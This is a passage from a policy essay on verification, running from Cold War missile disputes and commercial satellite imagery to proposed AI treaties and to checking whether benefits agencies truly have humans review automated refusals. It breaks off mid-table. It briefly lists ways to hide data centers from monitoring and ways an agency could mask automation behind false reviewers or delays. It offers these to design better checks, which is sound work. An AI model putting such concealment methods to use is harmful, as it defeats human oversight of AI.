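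In November 2018 Daniel Coats, the director of national intelligence, explained the charge. He said Russia had flown the missile well over 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed if the missile was meant to be launched from ships or aircraft. Russia had also flown it less than 500 kilometers from a mobile launcher. Each kind of test could be lawful by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile, ground-launched missile with a forbidden range. Coats thought Russia had arranged the tests this way to disguise what it was doing.

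His account made the charge understandable, but outsiders could not check his claim that the same missile had made both kinds of flight. Proving it would presumably have meant publishing tracking data or intercepted signals, which would have shown Russia how well the United States could follow a test. A photograph would have been safer to release but much less useful, since it might show a launcher at a base but not how far the missile could fly.

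On 23 January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's canister to journalists and foreign military attachés. Russian officials said the 9M729 was slightly longer than a similar permitted missile because of its larger warhead and guidance system. American officials stayed away, arguing that a canister on display could not establish the missile's range. They were right, but the evidence the United States had made public could not establish it either.

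The treaty ended that August. Russia's late admission that the missile existed makes its earlier denials hard to trust, so the American charge was probably true. But people without access to the intelligence had to judge it mainly by how much they trusted each government.

### What commercial satellites can show

Planet Labs, a San Francisco company, operates more than 200 satellites and can photograph most of the Earth's land once a day, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026). Other companies, such as Vantor (formerly Maxar) and Airbus, sell sharper images of smaller areas. An analyst can look for changes in Planet's frequent images and then buy a sharper one of the place that changed. Airbus charges in the low hundreds of dollars for a single image. The analyst can also go back through old images to find out when digging at a site began.

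Companies also sell radar images, and software can compare two images of the same place and mark what has moved. Morić and Korda give an example from Dyagilevo, a Russian air base, in which software detected and classified airplanes and helicopters. They write that large-scale silo construction is "now nearly impossible to conceal".

Publishing a commercial image reveals very little about the satellite, because the company already advertises what the satellite can do. This removes one of the main reasons for secrecy in disputes such as the one over the 9M729 missile. Commercial images would not have settled that dispute, though, because no commercial camera can measure a missile's range. Commercial satellites are most useful for finding large, fixed structures that take a long time to build, which Corona was also good at finding in the 1960s.

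### The Chinese silo fields

In June 2021 Decker Eveleth, a former fellow at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California, found a large group of missile silos under construction in the desert near Yumen, in northwestern China. Lewis and Eveleth put the number at 120 in *Chinese ICBM Silos* (2021). The satellite images came from Planet, and the search built on their earlier work listing the units of China's missile force. The search still took weeks, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *China is building more than 100 new missile silos* (2021).

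Many of the silos were under inflatable domes about 70 meters wide, which Shephard Media's *What’s the reason behind China’s ICBM silo building spree?* describes as a way to hide construction details from satellites. The domes hid the details but made the site easier to recognize, because analysts had already seen similar domes at Jilantai, where China trains its missile crews.

Other analysts reported two more fields by mid-August. The Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* credits the second field to Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists, and the third to the China Aerospace Studies Institute. The institute belongs to the US Air Force, so not all of these observers were private. The later estimates in the table come from Korda and Kristensen.

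| Field | First public report | Silos counted in 2021 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yumen, Gansu | 30 June 2021 | 119 or 120 | 120 |
| Hami, Xinjiang | 26 July 2021 | 110 | 110 |
| Hanggin Banner, Inner Mongolia | 12 August 2021 | A few dozen | About 90 |

The first two counts barely changed, while the third rose as construction went on. Some Chinese commentators suggested that the Yumen site was a wind farm. Sharper images Maxar took later in 2021 showed significant progress at all three fields, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction*. The Chinese government had at that point neither confirmed nor denied that the fields were for missiles. The Pentagon's 2022 report on the Chinese military listed at least 300 silos in the three fields, which fits the private estimates.

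The number of missiles was much less certain. According to the first news report, it could be far smaller than the number of silos, because China had built decoy silos before. The United States had once planned to move missiles among a larger number of silos, so that Soviet planners would not know which to attack. In December 2025 the Pentagon estimated that China had probably loaded more than 100 missiles into the three fields. If that is close to the true figure, many of the silos were still empty four years after their discovery.

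US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces, responded to the Hami report on Twitter, saying that the public had discovered "what we have been saying all along", according to BusinessWorld. The command had indeed been warning about China's buildup for some time, but largely on evidence that the public could not see. The discoveries were also convenient for the command, because Congress was debating the cost of new American missiles.

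### Karber's estimate from tunnels

Ten years earlier, open sources had led to a much worse estimate of the same arsenal. Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon official who taught at Georgetown University, had his students collect material on the tunnels where China hides its missiles. They used satellite images, military journals, blogs and a television drama about Chinese artillery soldiers. Chinese media had reported that the tunnels were about 5,000 kilometers long. In November 2011, *The Washington Post* reported Karber's suggestion, based on the study, that China might have as many as 3,000 warheads, when most estimates were between 80 and 400.

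The tunnels were real, but their length is little evidence of how many warheads were inside. A country with only a few missiles has a strong reason to dig long tunnels, because a surprise attack could destroy its whole force, and moving the missiles around a long network makes them hard to hit. SALT II and START I also used visible objects to assign numbers to hidden ones, but both governments had agreed on the conversion and knew roughly how inaccurate it was, whereas nobody had established how many warheads to expect per kilometer of Chinese tunnel.

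The sourcing of the warhead figure was a separate weakness. Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists traced the figure to Chinese internet posts that repeated unsupported claims from the 1990s. A researcher who finds the same number on several websites may mistake one source for several.

A rough calculation would also have cast doubt on the figure. A warhead needs about 4 kilograms of plutonium, so 3,000 warheads would need about 12 metric tons. Independent estimates of China's military plutonium stock were around 2 or 3 tons, and China had apparently stopped producing plutonium for weapons by about 1990. In 2020 the Pentagon put the number of Chinese warheads in the low 200s.

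Karber did tell the *Post* that he did not know how many weapons China had, and that no one else in the arms control community did either. The large number got more attention than this caveat. Congress later ordered Strategic Command to report on the tunnels.

The silo counts were easier to check than the figure of 3,000 warheads, because another analyst could buy pictures of the same desert and count the domes. Pictures of tunnel entrances could not confirm or refute the warhead figure. The 2021 analysts also said that they were counting silos and did not know how many missiles would go into them.

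### Whether bought images count as national technical means

No arms treaty prevents a government from using a company's satellite images as evidence. It is less clear whether a non-interference clause protects the company's satellite, because the treaties do not define national technical means.

One argument that the ABM Treaty protects commercial satellites is that a satellite on which a government has leased time is "at its disposal", as the treaty puts it, in an ordinary sense. The counterargument is that the treaty covers "national" means of verification, and a satellite that also serves farmers and newspapers doesn't obviously become a nation's own equipment because an intelligence agency is one of its customers. The CFE Treaty of 1990 protected "multinational" means as well as national ones but did not mention commercial ones, although a French company had been selling satellite images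 since 1986.

No court or treaty commission seems to have decided whether treaty protections for verification satellites cover commercial ones. The case for protection is probably strongest when a government directs the satellite itself, and weakest when it only buys pictures from a catalog. In October 2022 a Russian diplomat told a United Nations committee that commercial satellites could be legitimate targets for retaliation if they were helping Ukraine. New START was still in force, so Russia evidently did not think the treaty protected them. Russia might have answered that those satellites were supporting a war and not verifying a treaty.

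The Outer Space Treaty offers some weaker protection. It makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space, so the treaty's duty of "due regard" probably covers a company's satellite as well as a government's.

A private analyst has no standing under the bilateral treaties, because only the two governments could bring a question to the Standing Consultative Commission. Eveleth could not have filed a complaint about Yumen, and China had also never accepted a limit on silos. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which is not in force, would let a state request an inspection based on its national technical means or on the treaty's own monitoring network. An analyst's finding could support such a request only if a government adopted it, and that government might then have to argue that a purchased satellite image counts as national technical means.

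Analysts therefore rely on the law of the country where they work. Eveleth and Lewis could publish from California without China's permission. People who take pictures from the ground are at greater risk of being detained. During the 2026 war with Iran, Gulf governments detained dozens of people while trying to suppress images of Iranian drone attacks, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

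### The UN Remote Sensing Principles

In December 1986 the United Nations General Assembly adopted fifteen principles on observing the Earth from space. They do not require a state to get another's consent before photographing its territory, although some governments had wanted such a rule. In return, Principle XII gives the photographed state access to the data "on a non-discriminatory basis and on reasonable cost terms".

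This right would not have helped Eveleth. China could have asked for pictures of Yumen under Principle XII, but a researcher in California or a neighboring country worried about Chinese missiles could not. The principles also define remote sensing by its purpose, listing natural resources, land use and the protection of the environment. On a strict reading, they do not cover looking for missile silos.

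Kuwait might have had a better claim in 2026, when Iranian attacks damaged sites on its territory and American companies withheld pictures of the region. It could have argued that assessing the damage was a matter of land use or environmental protection. But a General Assembly resolution is not binding by itself. Some lawyers think parts of this one have become customary law, which would give such a request more weight.

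### American control over the companies

Since 1992, American companies have needed a federal license to operate imaging satellites. Under the license, the government can order a company to withhold images for reasons of national security, a power known as "shutter control". The Columbia Journalism Review explains that the order is largely protected from challenge under the First Amendment's guarantee of press freedom because it goes to a satellite company and not to a newspaper.

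The government has never formally used the power. A 2020 rule update narrowed it, partly because foreign satellites could supply much of the same data. Any restriction now must be for the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary". Another law limits how detailed American companies' satellite images of Israel may be. The resolution limit was about 2 meters for many years, until the government relaxed it to 40 centimeters in 2020.

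The US government can also control access to images as a customer. In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the Pentagon bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in high resolution. In 2025, President Trump paused intelligence sharing and aid to Ukraine. The United States then temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to unclassified commercial images that the US government had bought, though the satellites kept taking pictures.

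In May 2024 Ukraine announced an agreement with unnamed satellite companies to limit the distribution of images of its territory, because it feared that Russia would use them. A country under attack has good reason to want such a limit, but the limit also makes Ukraine's own claims harder to check.

### The restrictions of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first days of the war, journalists used commercial satellite images to show damage to American bases across the Gulf. Several outlets also found that the United States had probably carried out a strike on an elementary school that killed 175 people, a finding the Pentagon initially disputed. Much of the imagery came from Planet.

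On 6 March Planet announced that it would hold back new images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones for four days. Five days later it extended the delay to fourteen days and added Iran. At the time, Planet and Vantor said that no government had ordered their restrictions, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*.

On 4 April Planet told customers it would withhold images of the region indefinitely, including those taken since 9 March. It said the American government had asked all satellite companies to do this voluntarily. But Vantor, which was already restricting images of parts of the Middle East under its own policy, said it had not been contacted (Shakil, 2026, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*, Reuters). Either the request did not reach everyone or one account is incomplete.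 Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company or the government made such a decision, particularly when the government is a major customer.

Planet could legally have refused a voluntary request, but it had a strong commercial reason to comply. Defense and intelligence customers brought in $94.2 million, about three-quarters of its revenue, in the quarter it reported in June 2026, according to Alta Grove's *Planet reports 42% increase in Q1 revenue* (2026).

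Planet's chief executive, Will Marshall, complained to investors that people had mischaracterized the hold. He said that core customers still received images of the region immediately, and that the problem was publication. The media could get images when Planet judged that they posed no security risk. His defense confirms that the hold mainly restricted people who wanted to show the images to the public.

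The official reason was that Iran might use the images to choose targets. Iran could plausibly have done so, perhaps by getting them through another country, but the Columbia Journalism Review found no evidence that it had used any American company's images. Iran also had its own satellite pictures, and news outlets reported that it was getting more from China. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center, agreed that fresh images should be kept from an enemy, but thought that a two-week delay already did this. He guessed that the indefinite hold had more to do with preventing embarrassing discoveries. The targeting argument does seem weaker for a month-old picture of a building that has already been hit.

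Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, made the related criticism that Chinese and other competitors quickly offered images of the same places, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026). If so, a government with money and contacts could replace the lost images more easily than a charity or newspaper could.

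### Working without the main supplier

Journalists did find substitutes. In May, *The Washington Post* counted damage to 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites. Its reporters located 128 images published by Iranian state-affiliated media and compared 109 of them with pictures from Sentinel-2, a satellite mission in the European Union's Copernicus program (Kelevitch, 2026, *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*).

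The comparison guarded against faked damage, because an altered Iranian picture would probably not have matched the European one. It was less useful for finding damage that Iran had left out. The reporters found ten more damaged or destroyed structures by searching Planet's older images, which were still available. With newer images, they could have been more precise and confident.

Planet later reopened its archive. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported the change on 5 July, and Israel National News put the number of restored images at roughly 250,000. The BBC used them to study damage at Iranian military sites, but journalists had gone months without them. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, told the Columbia Journalism Review that independent images are most valuable in the first one to three days after a strike, when competing accounts are still unsettled.

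By November, access to Planet's images of the Middle East had been only partly restored, according to Militarnyi, which drew on an opinion article in *The New York Times*. The restrictions had also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon, where, according to Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026), such images help to assess harm to civilians. The House Intelligence Committee has asked for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that work with the government, which could give officials more influence over what the companies release.

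One response would be to create a supplier that no single government can pressure. Common Space, a nonprofit, wants to launch a satellite for journalists and humanitarian groups from a country outside American control, but it still has to find that country and raise the money. Copernicus is free and kept publishing during the war, but its images are too coarse for much detailed work, and it also depends on governments.

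Planet's decision would not have violated a non-interference clause even if one had covered its satellites, because nobody jammed or blinded them and its customers had no treaty right to the images. The research behind satellite-only verification also depends on commercial suppliers. Morić and Korda thank Planet and two radar companies, ICEYE and Capella Space, for sharing images. Open-source observers can lose their evidence whenever a supplier stops providing it, as can researchers who study a company using data it supplies.

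## What outsiders could observe and count under an AI agreement

Some proposed AI treaties already include the verification promises of the 1972 ABM Treaty. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building AI much smarter than people, by anything like current methods, would lead to human extinction. The book's website has a draft treaty to prevent this, whose Article X repeats Article XII of the ABM Treaty almost word for word. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a related draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) use the same clauses and acknowledge borrowing them.

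Both drafts would limit computing hardware, which takes up space and draws power. Outsiders would need something else to count under a delegation agreement, because it would limit who makes decisions.

### The 1972 clauses in two AI drafts

The table compares the two drafts with the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*.

| Subject | ABM Treaty | Book's draft | Institute's draft |
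|---|---|---|---|
| National technical means | Each party "shall use" its own | Each party "shall use" its own | Each party "uses" its own |
| Non-interference | Protects the one other party | Protects all other parties | Protects all other parties |
| Deliberate concealment | Banned, except for current construction, assembly, conversion and overhaul practices | Banned, with no exemption | Banned, with no exemption |
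| Insiders who report violations | No provision | Protection from retaliation, and asylum | Protection from retaliation, and asylum |
| Inspection of suspected sites | No provision | If a majority of the governing council approves | If the governing council approves by consensus |

The AI clause is stricter because it leaves out the exemption for current practices. Under the 1972 wording, a company that had always kept its servers in windowless sheds could have claimed that exemption. Neither AI draft allows this defense, perhaps because such a treaty would force the industry to change its practices anyway.

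But the drafters also copied the word "deliberate" without defining it, so the company could still say that it built the shed to keep out heat and thieves. The INF Treaty and START I had removed this weakness by dropping the word.

Scher and colleagues do not expect technical means to detect every dangerous violation, so they add inspections and protection for whistleblowers. A country would have 24 hours to admit inspectors and would face at most 20 inspections a year. The council that approves inspections would begin with two members, the United States and China. If "consensus" means both must agree, either could veto an inspection of its own sites. The book's draft requires only a majority, which would make a veto harder.

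A government that suspected a violation could also ask for an explanation. Under the institute's draft, the other side would have to acknowledge the question within 36 hours and answer it within five days, whereas the argument over the purpose of the Krasnoyarsk radar lasted six years.

Both drafts are meant for many countries, and such a ban on concealment would have few precedents. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found seven concealment bans in the Uppsala database, all in treaties between two parties.

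### Chips, power and data centers

Developers train an AI model by running enormous numbers of mathematical operations on specialized chips. Scher and colleagues would ban any training that takes more than 10²⁴ operations, and would require approval and monitoring for training above 10²². They would prefer to limit a model's capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training. SALT II made a similar compromise by limiting launchers, because satellites could not count warheads.

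The draft also limits unmonitored chips. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, Nvidia chips widely used for AI, would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running efficiently, they would take about a week to reach the lower training threshold and two years to reach the higher one, so cheating with a hidden cluster of that size would be slow.

Scher and colleagues think that outsiders could easily locate 100,000 chips in one place from the building and its power use, and probably 10,000 as well. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. The limit of 16 is far below what a satellite could check, so countries would register their clusters within 120 days, update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Investigators could also use sales records and interview technicians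 who build data centers.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, had earlier listed ten ways to detect unauthorized training or data centers. They call five of these national technical means:

- remote sensing, including satellite pictures and infrared images of waste heat
- monitoring of electricity use
- customs records of chip shipments
- financial records of large purchases
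- whistleblowers

The other five are three kinds of inspection and two features that manufacturers could build into chips, one to track a chip's location and one to report forbidden uses. Wasil and colleagues suggest that countries protect remote sensing with promises not to interfere with it, like those in START.

Including whistleblowers stretches the term well beyond its use in arms treaties. If the non-interference clause covered them, a government that silenced one of its own engineers would arguably violate it, much as it would by jamming a satellite. The negotiators didn't agree to that rule in 1972, though it might be a good one. The two AI drafts avoid the problem by protecting whistleblowers in a separate paragraph.

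Wasil and colleagues also describe how a government could defeat each method. It could put a data center inside a power plant to disguise the electricity use, or pump the waste heat into a lake. Most of these tricks are expensive, and some would leave traces of their own.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, is more cautious about what outsiders can learn unaided. They think one country can see roughly how much another is investing in chips and power, but cannot reliably see what the chips are computing. They therefore consider unilateral observation "of limited use" for checking rules about computation. They conclude that such rules for data centers cannot be verified today, but could be after five years of serious effort. One scheme would require special monitoring hardware in the data centers and a separate center, which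 both sides had checked and trusted, to analyze sensitive records.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, calls a large training run "a reasonably visible industrial event" but sees two difficulties. First, computation is only a stand-in for ability, because a developer can also improve a model's answers without a new training run, by letting it compute for longer on each question. Second, a data center can serve permitted and forbidden purposes at once. Daley borrows a comparison between a missile silo, which has one obvious use, and a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. An inspector who looked closely enough to tell what a fermenter was making might also learn trade secrets.

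Andersson Sundén and colleagues at Uppsala also have doubts about inspections. They note that arms inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Inspection methods would also need constant revision because AI changes every 6 to 24 months, whereas the procedures written for chemical weapons in 1997 still largely work.

*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scored the verification provisions of 31 arms agreements out of 100. START I scored 59 and New START 57, but the Biological Weapons Convention scored only 19, although it covers weapons that could kill enormous numbers of people. The researchers chose the weights behind the scores, so small differences mean little, but the large gap fits their conclusion that agreements among many countries tend to have weaker verification, even for equally dangerous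 weapons. For AI, they expect reporting requirements to be more feasible than deep access to systems and training data, which they think would be hard to carry out and justify.

### Why delegation is harder to see

A benefits agency could let software decide which claims to refuse and still keep the same building, staff and letterhead. The change would produce no visible sign like the fins that distinguish a nuclear-capable B-52.

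The computing would also be too small to notice. Suppose a language model reads 9,000 claim files of 10,000 tokens (word fragments) each and performs 200 billion operations per token. That would take 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations. Sixteen H100 chips, the most that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, could do this in about 19 minutes. A program that applied fixed rules could probably do the job on an ordinary office computer.

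Even the monitoring hardware that Harack and colleagues envisage would miss the important fact, which is how carefully an official reviewed a model's recommendation. The hardware might prove that a model had processed a claimant's file and recommended a refusal, but the record of that computation would be the same whether an official then studied the file for half an hour or clicked "approve" at once.

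The institute's draft faces a similar problem with its proposed ban on research into more efficient ways of training AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that some of this research might need only a few people and commonly available hardware. They therefore propose that officials monitor the researchers by interviewing them, tracking where they work and placing auditors inside some organizations.

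Outsiders might also count human work under a delegation agreement, because an agency that promises human decisions needs people with the time to make them.

### Trading records that name the decider

European financial law already requires firms to record whether a person or a program made a trading decision. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/580* (2017), part of the MiFID II rules, requires stock exchanges and other trading venues to keep two such entries for each order. One identifies the "person or computer algorithm" in the trading firm responsible for the investment decision, and the other identifies the one responsible for carrying it out. People are identified by a national identity number and algorithms by a code of up to 50 characters. The investment entry stays blank if no person or algorithm in the firm made the decision, as when a client chose the shares.

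Equiduct's *Record Keeping Specification* describes how members of the trading venue send a short code with each order, and how the venue matches each code to the full identity of the person or algorithm it represents.

*Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*, from the handbook of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, requires each identifying code to belong to one set of programming instructions or one trading strategy, so a firm cannot lawfully use one code for all its software. The firm must also use each code consistently and never reassign it to a different algorithm.

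The rules are meant to catch market abuse and do not limit how many decisions a firm may automate. But a regulator who can sort orders by whether a person or an algorithm decided them could also count them. If the law capped the share of orders that algorithms may decide, the regulator would already have the records needed to calculate that share.

These records are available to regulators but not to the public. According to the European Commission, firms must report completed transactions by the end of the next working day. Firms and trading venues must keep order records for five years and hand them over when a regulator asks.

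The rules are less clear about decisions that people and software share. When both help carry out an order, the firm must name whichever was primarily responsible. The article on investment decisions covers several people deciding together, whom the firm must rank by criteria it set in advance. It has no rule for a person and an algorithm deciding together. The FCA's July 2023 newsletter, *Market Watch 74*, fills this gap by telling firms to name the person or algorithm with primary responsibility, both when carrying out orders and when making investment decisions.

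In every case the firm chooses the name. Financial Institutions News' *Market Watch considers transaction reporting issues* (2023) reports that some firms had been naming senior managers who oversaw decisions, and that the FCA questioned whether this was appropriate. The actual decision-maker may have been a junior trader rather than an algorithm, but either way the records could name a human who had not made the decision.

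Regulators use a different test to decide what counts as algorithmic trading. According to a supervisory briefing published by the Dutch regulator AFM, trading is algorithmic if software sets any detail of an order, such as its price or timing, even if a human intervenes. Software that only routes orders, handles paperwork after the trade, or alerts a trader to an opportunity doesn't count. So an order can be algorithmic trading even though the record names a person as responsible for it.

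A delegation agreement could borrow either test. Under the "any detail" test, a refusal would count as automated if software had chosen the outcome or the legal reason, whoever signed the letter. Software that only pointed out a missing payslip would be allowed. An auditor could apply this test by examining what the program does, without judging how much an official contributed. But it would overcount, as SALT II's type rules did, by including cases where an official had carefully checked the software's answer.

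The trading rules seem fairly secure for now. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, considered revising the standards for both kinds of record in 2025 but proposed no changes, according to RegAlert's *Final Report on RTS 22 on transaction data reporting and RTS 24* (2025). ESMA's *Final Report on the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026) listed entries that regulators could stop pursuing, such as the one that marks short sales. The list did not include the entry for the investment decision-maker, but this is weak evidence that regulators value that entry, because the list covered only optional ones. ESMA expects a new, merged reporting system in the second half of 2031 at the earliest and has not yet decided what it will contain.

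### Counting refusals against working hours

A name on a record is more useful when an auditor can compare the number of records bearing that name with the time available. If one official's name appears on 600 refusals from an eight-hour day, she had an average of 48 seconds for each. Outsiders can do the same calculation for a whole agency, even if they cannot see any names.

Suppose an agreement requires a human to spend at least six minutes reviewing each refusal, and an agency with 40 reviewers who work eight hours a day issues 9,000 refusals a day.

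1. Forty reviewers working eight hours have 320 hours, or 19,200 minutes.
2. At six minutes each, they can review at most 3,200 refusals a day.
3. The agency issued 9,000, so at least 5,800 of them, or 64 percent, broke the rule.

The calculation gives a lower bound because it assumes, in the agency's favor, that reviewers take no breaks, attend no meetings and never spend longer than the minimum on a difficult case. If they lost a quarter of the day to other things, they could review only 2,400 refusals, and at least 6,600 would have broken the rule.

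One day's figures could be misleading, though, because the agency might have reviewed thousands of refusals over several weeks and mailed them all on the same day. An observer should therefore total the figures over a longer period. Over 20 working days, the 40 reviewers could handle 64,000 refusals, while the agency would have issued 180,000. A backlog of already reviewed cases could explain the difference only if it held at least 116,000 cases.

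The six-minute minimum is arbitrary, since a missing signature might take one minute to confirm and a disputed medical report might take an hour. Daley recalls a similar problem from early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a proposed nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven. Neither side could use instruments to determine the right number, because each proposal reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept. The parties to a delegation agreement would similarly have to settle on a number of minutes.

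The choice changes the result considerably, as does the number of reviewers.

| Reviewers | Minutes per refusal | Most they can review in a day | Fewest violations among 9,000 refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6 | 3,200 | 5,800 (64%) |
| 40 | 3 | 6,400 | 2,600 (29%) |
| 40 | 2 | 9,600 | None |
| 120 | 6 | 9,600 | None |

Regardless of the rule, if 40 people reviewed 9,000 refusals in an eight-hour day, they spent an average of no more than 2 minutes and 8 seconds on each. Readers could decide whether that was enough time to understand a claim.

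Unlike some of the AI monitoring that the Uppsala researchers doubted, comparing letters with working hours does not require an auditor to be a leading AI engineer, and the calculation will not go out of date when the agency buys a better model.

### How delays and false headcounts affect the total

Delaying each refusal by a random number of days would hide how fast the software worked. But the agency would still issue 9,000 refusals a day once the first delayed letters went out, so comparing that number with working hours would lead to the same conclusion.

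To make the total look right, the agency would have to release only 3,200 a day. The other 5,800 would pile up each day, and after 20 working days 116,000 people would be waiting for an answer, many of whom would presumably complain.

An easier way for the agency to lower its count of refusals is to relabel them. It could "close" a claim for lack of information or "suspend" a payment indefinitely. To prevent this, a counting rule would need to include every outcome that leaves a claimant with less than she asked for.

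Outsiders also need to know the total. The agency might publish it, but claimants could sometimes estimate it if the letters carried consecutive numbers. Allied statisticians estimated German tank production this way from serial numbers during the Second World War. Suppose 20 claimants chosen at random compare letters from the same day, numbered from 1, and the highest number is 8,600. The standard estimate adds one-twentieth to that number and subtracts one, giving about 9,030 letters. This method would not work if the agency numbered its letters randomly.

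The weakest part of the calculation is the number of reviewers. If the agency claimed to have 120, they could review up to 9,600 refusals a day, so the 9,000 it issued would look possible. Even 113 reviewers would be enough. If the agency also added random delays, neither the timing nor the total would reveal the automation.

The headcount therefore has to come from somebody other than the agency. Tax authorities receive payroll records, and pension funds record how many people they cover. To invent 80 employees, the agency would have to lie to them too, and probably pay tax on salaries that nobody earned.

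The agency could inflate the number of reviewers without inventing anyone, by giving that title to 80 people who spend the day answering telephones. All 120 reviewers would appear on the payroll, but most of their hours would go to other work. An observer could respond by estimating the time needed for all the tasks the agency says humans do and comparing it with the hours its whole staff works. If the same people supposedly reviewed 9,000 refusals and answered 5,000 calls, the work might again take more time than they had. This check would require more data, and the agency could dispute each new estimate of how long a task takes.

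### Reviewers who approve without thinking

Suppose the agency does employ 120 full-time reviewers. Each opens a file, reads the news for six minutes with the file still on the screen, and clicks "approve". The payroll is accurate and the staff hours are sufficient for human review, but the software has made all the decisions.

Outsiders might count how often reviewers disagree with the software. Reviewers who changed none of 9,000 recommendations may not have been reading them. But the software might have been right each time, particularly if it handled only simple cases. An agency that knew outsiders were watching this figure could tell its reviewers to reverse one recommendation in fifty, whatever the files contained.

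A better test would be to plant flawed recommendations among the real ones, as *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes for AI developers. A reviewer who approved a refusal meant for another claimant would clearly not have read the file. But planting false cases requires access to the agency's system, which claimants and journalists don't have.

Reviewers know whether they read the files. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular interviews with AI developers' employees, since an employer may prevent potential whistleblowers from making contact. Interviews with benefits reviewers might reveal an order to approve everything. They would be less helpful with a reviewer who reads each file, trusts the software and always agrees with it, because she could honestly say that she made every decision.

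## A rule against masking automation

A benefits agency that issues its software's refusals under an official's name may have broken a promise that people will decide claims. Outsiders would find this hard to prove because the official's name hides the software's role. A delegation agreement could make this concealment itself a violation, as the arms treaties did with covers over missile silos.

### An illustrative clause

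The draft below is an illustration, and no government or organization has proposed it. A "reserved decision" is one that the agreement keeps for people, such as refusing a claim.

> An organization shall not alter or hide the signs of how it makes reserved decisions in a way that would mislead a reasonable observer about whether people or software made them. In particular, it shall not (a) name a person as the maker of a decision unless that person examined the case and had authority to change the outcome; (b) delay the release of a decision without stating when it reached that decision; or (c) report reviewers who did not review cases, or review hours that nobody worked. Encryption, protection of personal data, security measures and standard wording do not breach this clause if the organization keeps an accurate record of who or what made each decision, and when. An organization's purpose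 affects the penalty but not whether it has breached this clause. An organization that discovers masking it did not intend pays no penalty if it reports the masking promptly and corrects it within 30 days.

### What the draft forbids

Paragraph 1 covers altering as well as hiding, because random delays change the pattern of refusals and deleting timestamps removes it. The paragraph applies only to reserved decisions, so the agency could let software sort the mail or pay obvious claims without telling anyone.

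The draft uses a "reasonable observer" standard because a complaint under the later arms treaties could reveal what the complaining country's satellites could see. A court applying the draft would ask whether the agency's letters and records would mislead an ordinary, informed reader, so the person complaining would not have to reveal how she noticed the automation.

Paragraph 2(a) deals with false authorship. An official who approves a screenful of refusals at once has not examined the cases, and a clerk whose manager forbids her to overrule the software has no authority over the outcome. European data protection regulators use a similar test under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, asking whether the person involved has the authority and competence to change the decision. The draft would still be hard to apply to a reviewer who opens each file but does not read it.

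Artificial delay is harder to define. A ban on all delay would outlaw weekly mailings, but if the ban covered only delay "intended to deceive", the agency could blame postage costs. Paragraph 2(b) therefore allows any delay that the agency discloses. If the software refused a claim on 3 March and the agency mailed the letter on 12 March, the claimant would see both dates. The agency could print a false date, but that date might not match its own computer logs, and nobody would have to argue about the agency's motive.

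Paragraph 2(c) covers invented staff, as well as real employees whom the agency counts as reviewers although they do other work.

### What it exempts

An honest agency has to encrypt claimants' files, and it may need to keep its fraud-detection methods secret. Officials who deny benefits sometimes receive threats, so a letter could carry a staff number or a pseudonym instead of a name, as long as the record ties the letter to one person.

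Form letters need an exemption because they look automated even when a person decided the case. The draft allows an official who decides a case herself to use a template or have a language model write the letter, because it concerns who made the decision, not who wrote the text.

All of these exemptions depend on an accurate record, which SALT II did not require for encrypted telemetry. Under the draft, a complainant could ignore what the agency had encrypted and ask only whether the record existed and was accurate, though someone outside the agency would need a right to see the record.

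Unlike the 1972 treaties, the draft does not exempt current practices. An agency that had always named its director as the person who decided every claim would have to stop doing so.

### Effect for the breach, intent for the penalty

Paragraph 4 follows the later arms treaties and judges a breach by its effect, because a claimant cannot know why her letter took nine days. Purpose matters afterward, when a court can order the agency to hand over its emails. A manager who told staff to spread out refusals so that they looked natural would deserve a much larger fine than one who forgot to put the decision date on a new template.

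A test based only on effect would be harsh on the forgetful manager and would give an agency that found a problem a reason not to report it. The exemption in paragraph 5 addresses both problems. An agency might abuse the exemption by claiming to discover the same fault every year, so it should probably apply only once to each kind of fault.

### Existing bans on disguise

Several laws already forbid some kind of disguise, though they differ in who can act and what they have to prove.

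| Law | Who may act | What they must prove | How violations came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | National authorities, to whom anyone may complain | An AI system dealt directly with people and its provider had not designed it to tell them | No prominent case yet |
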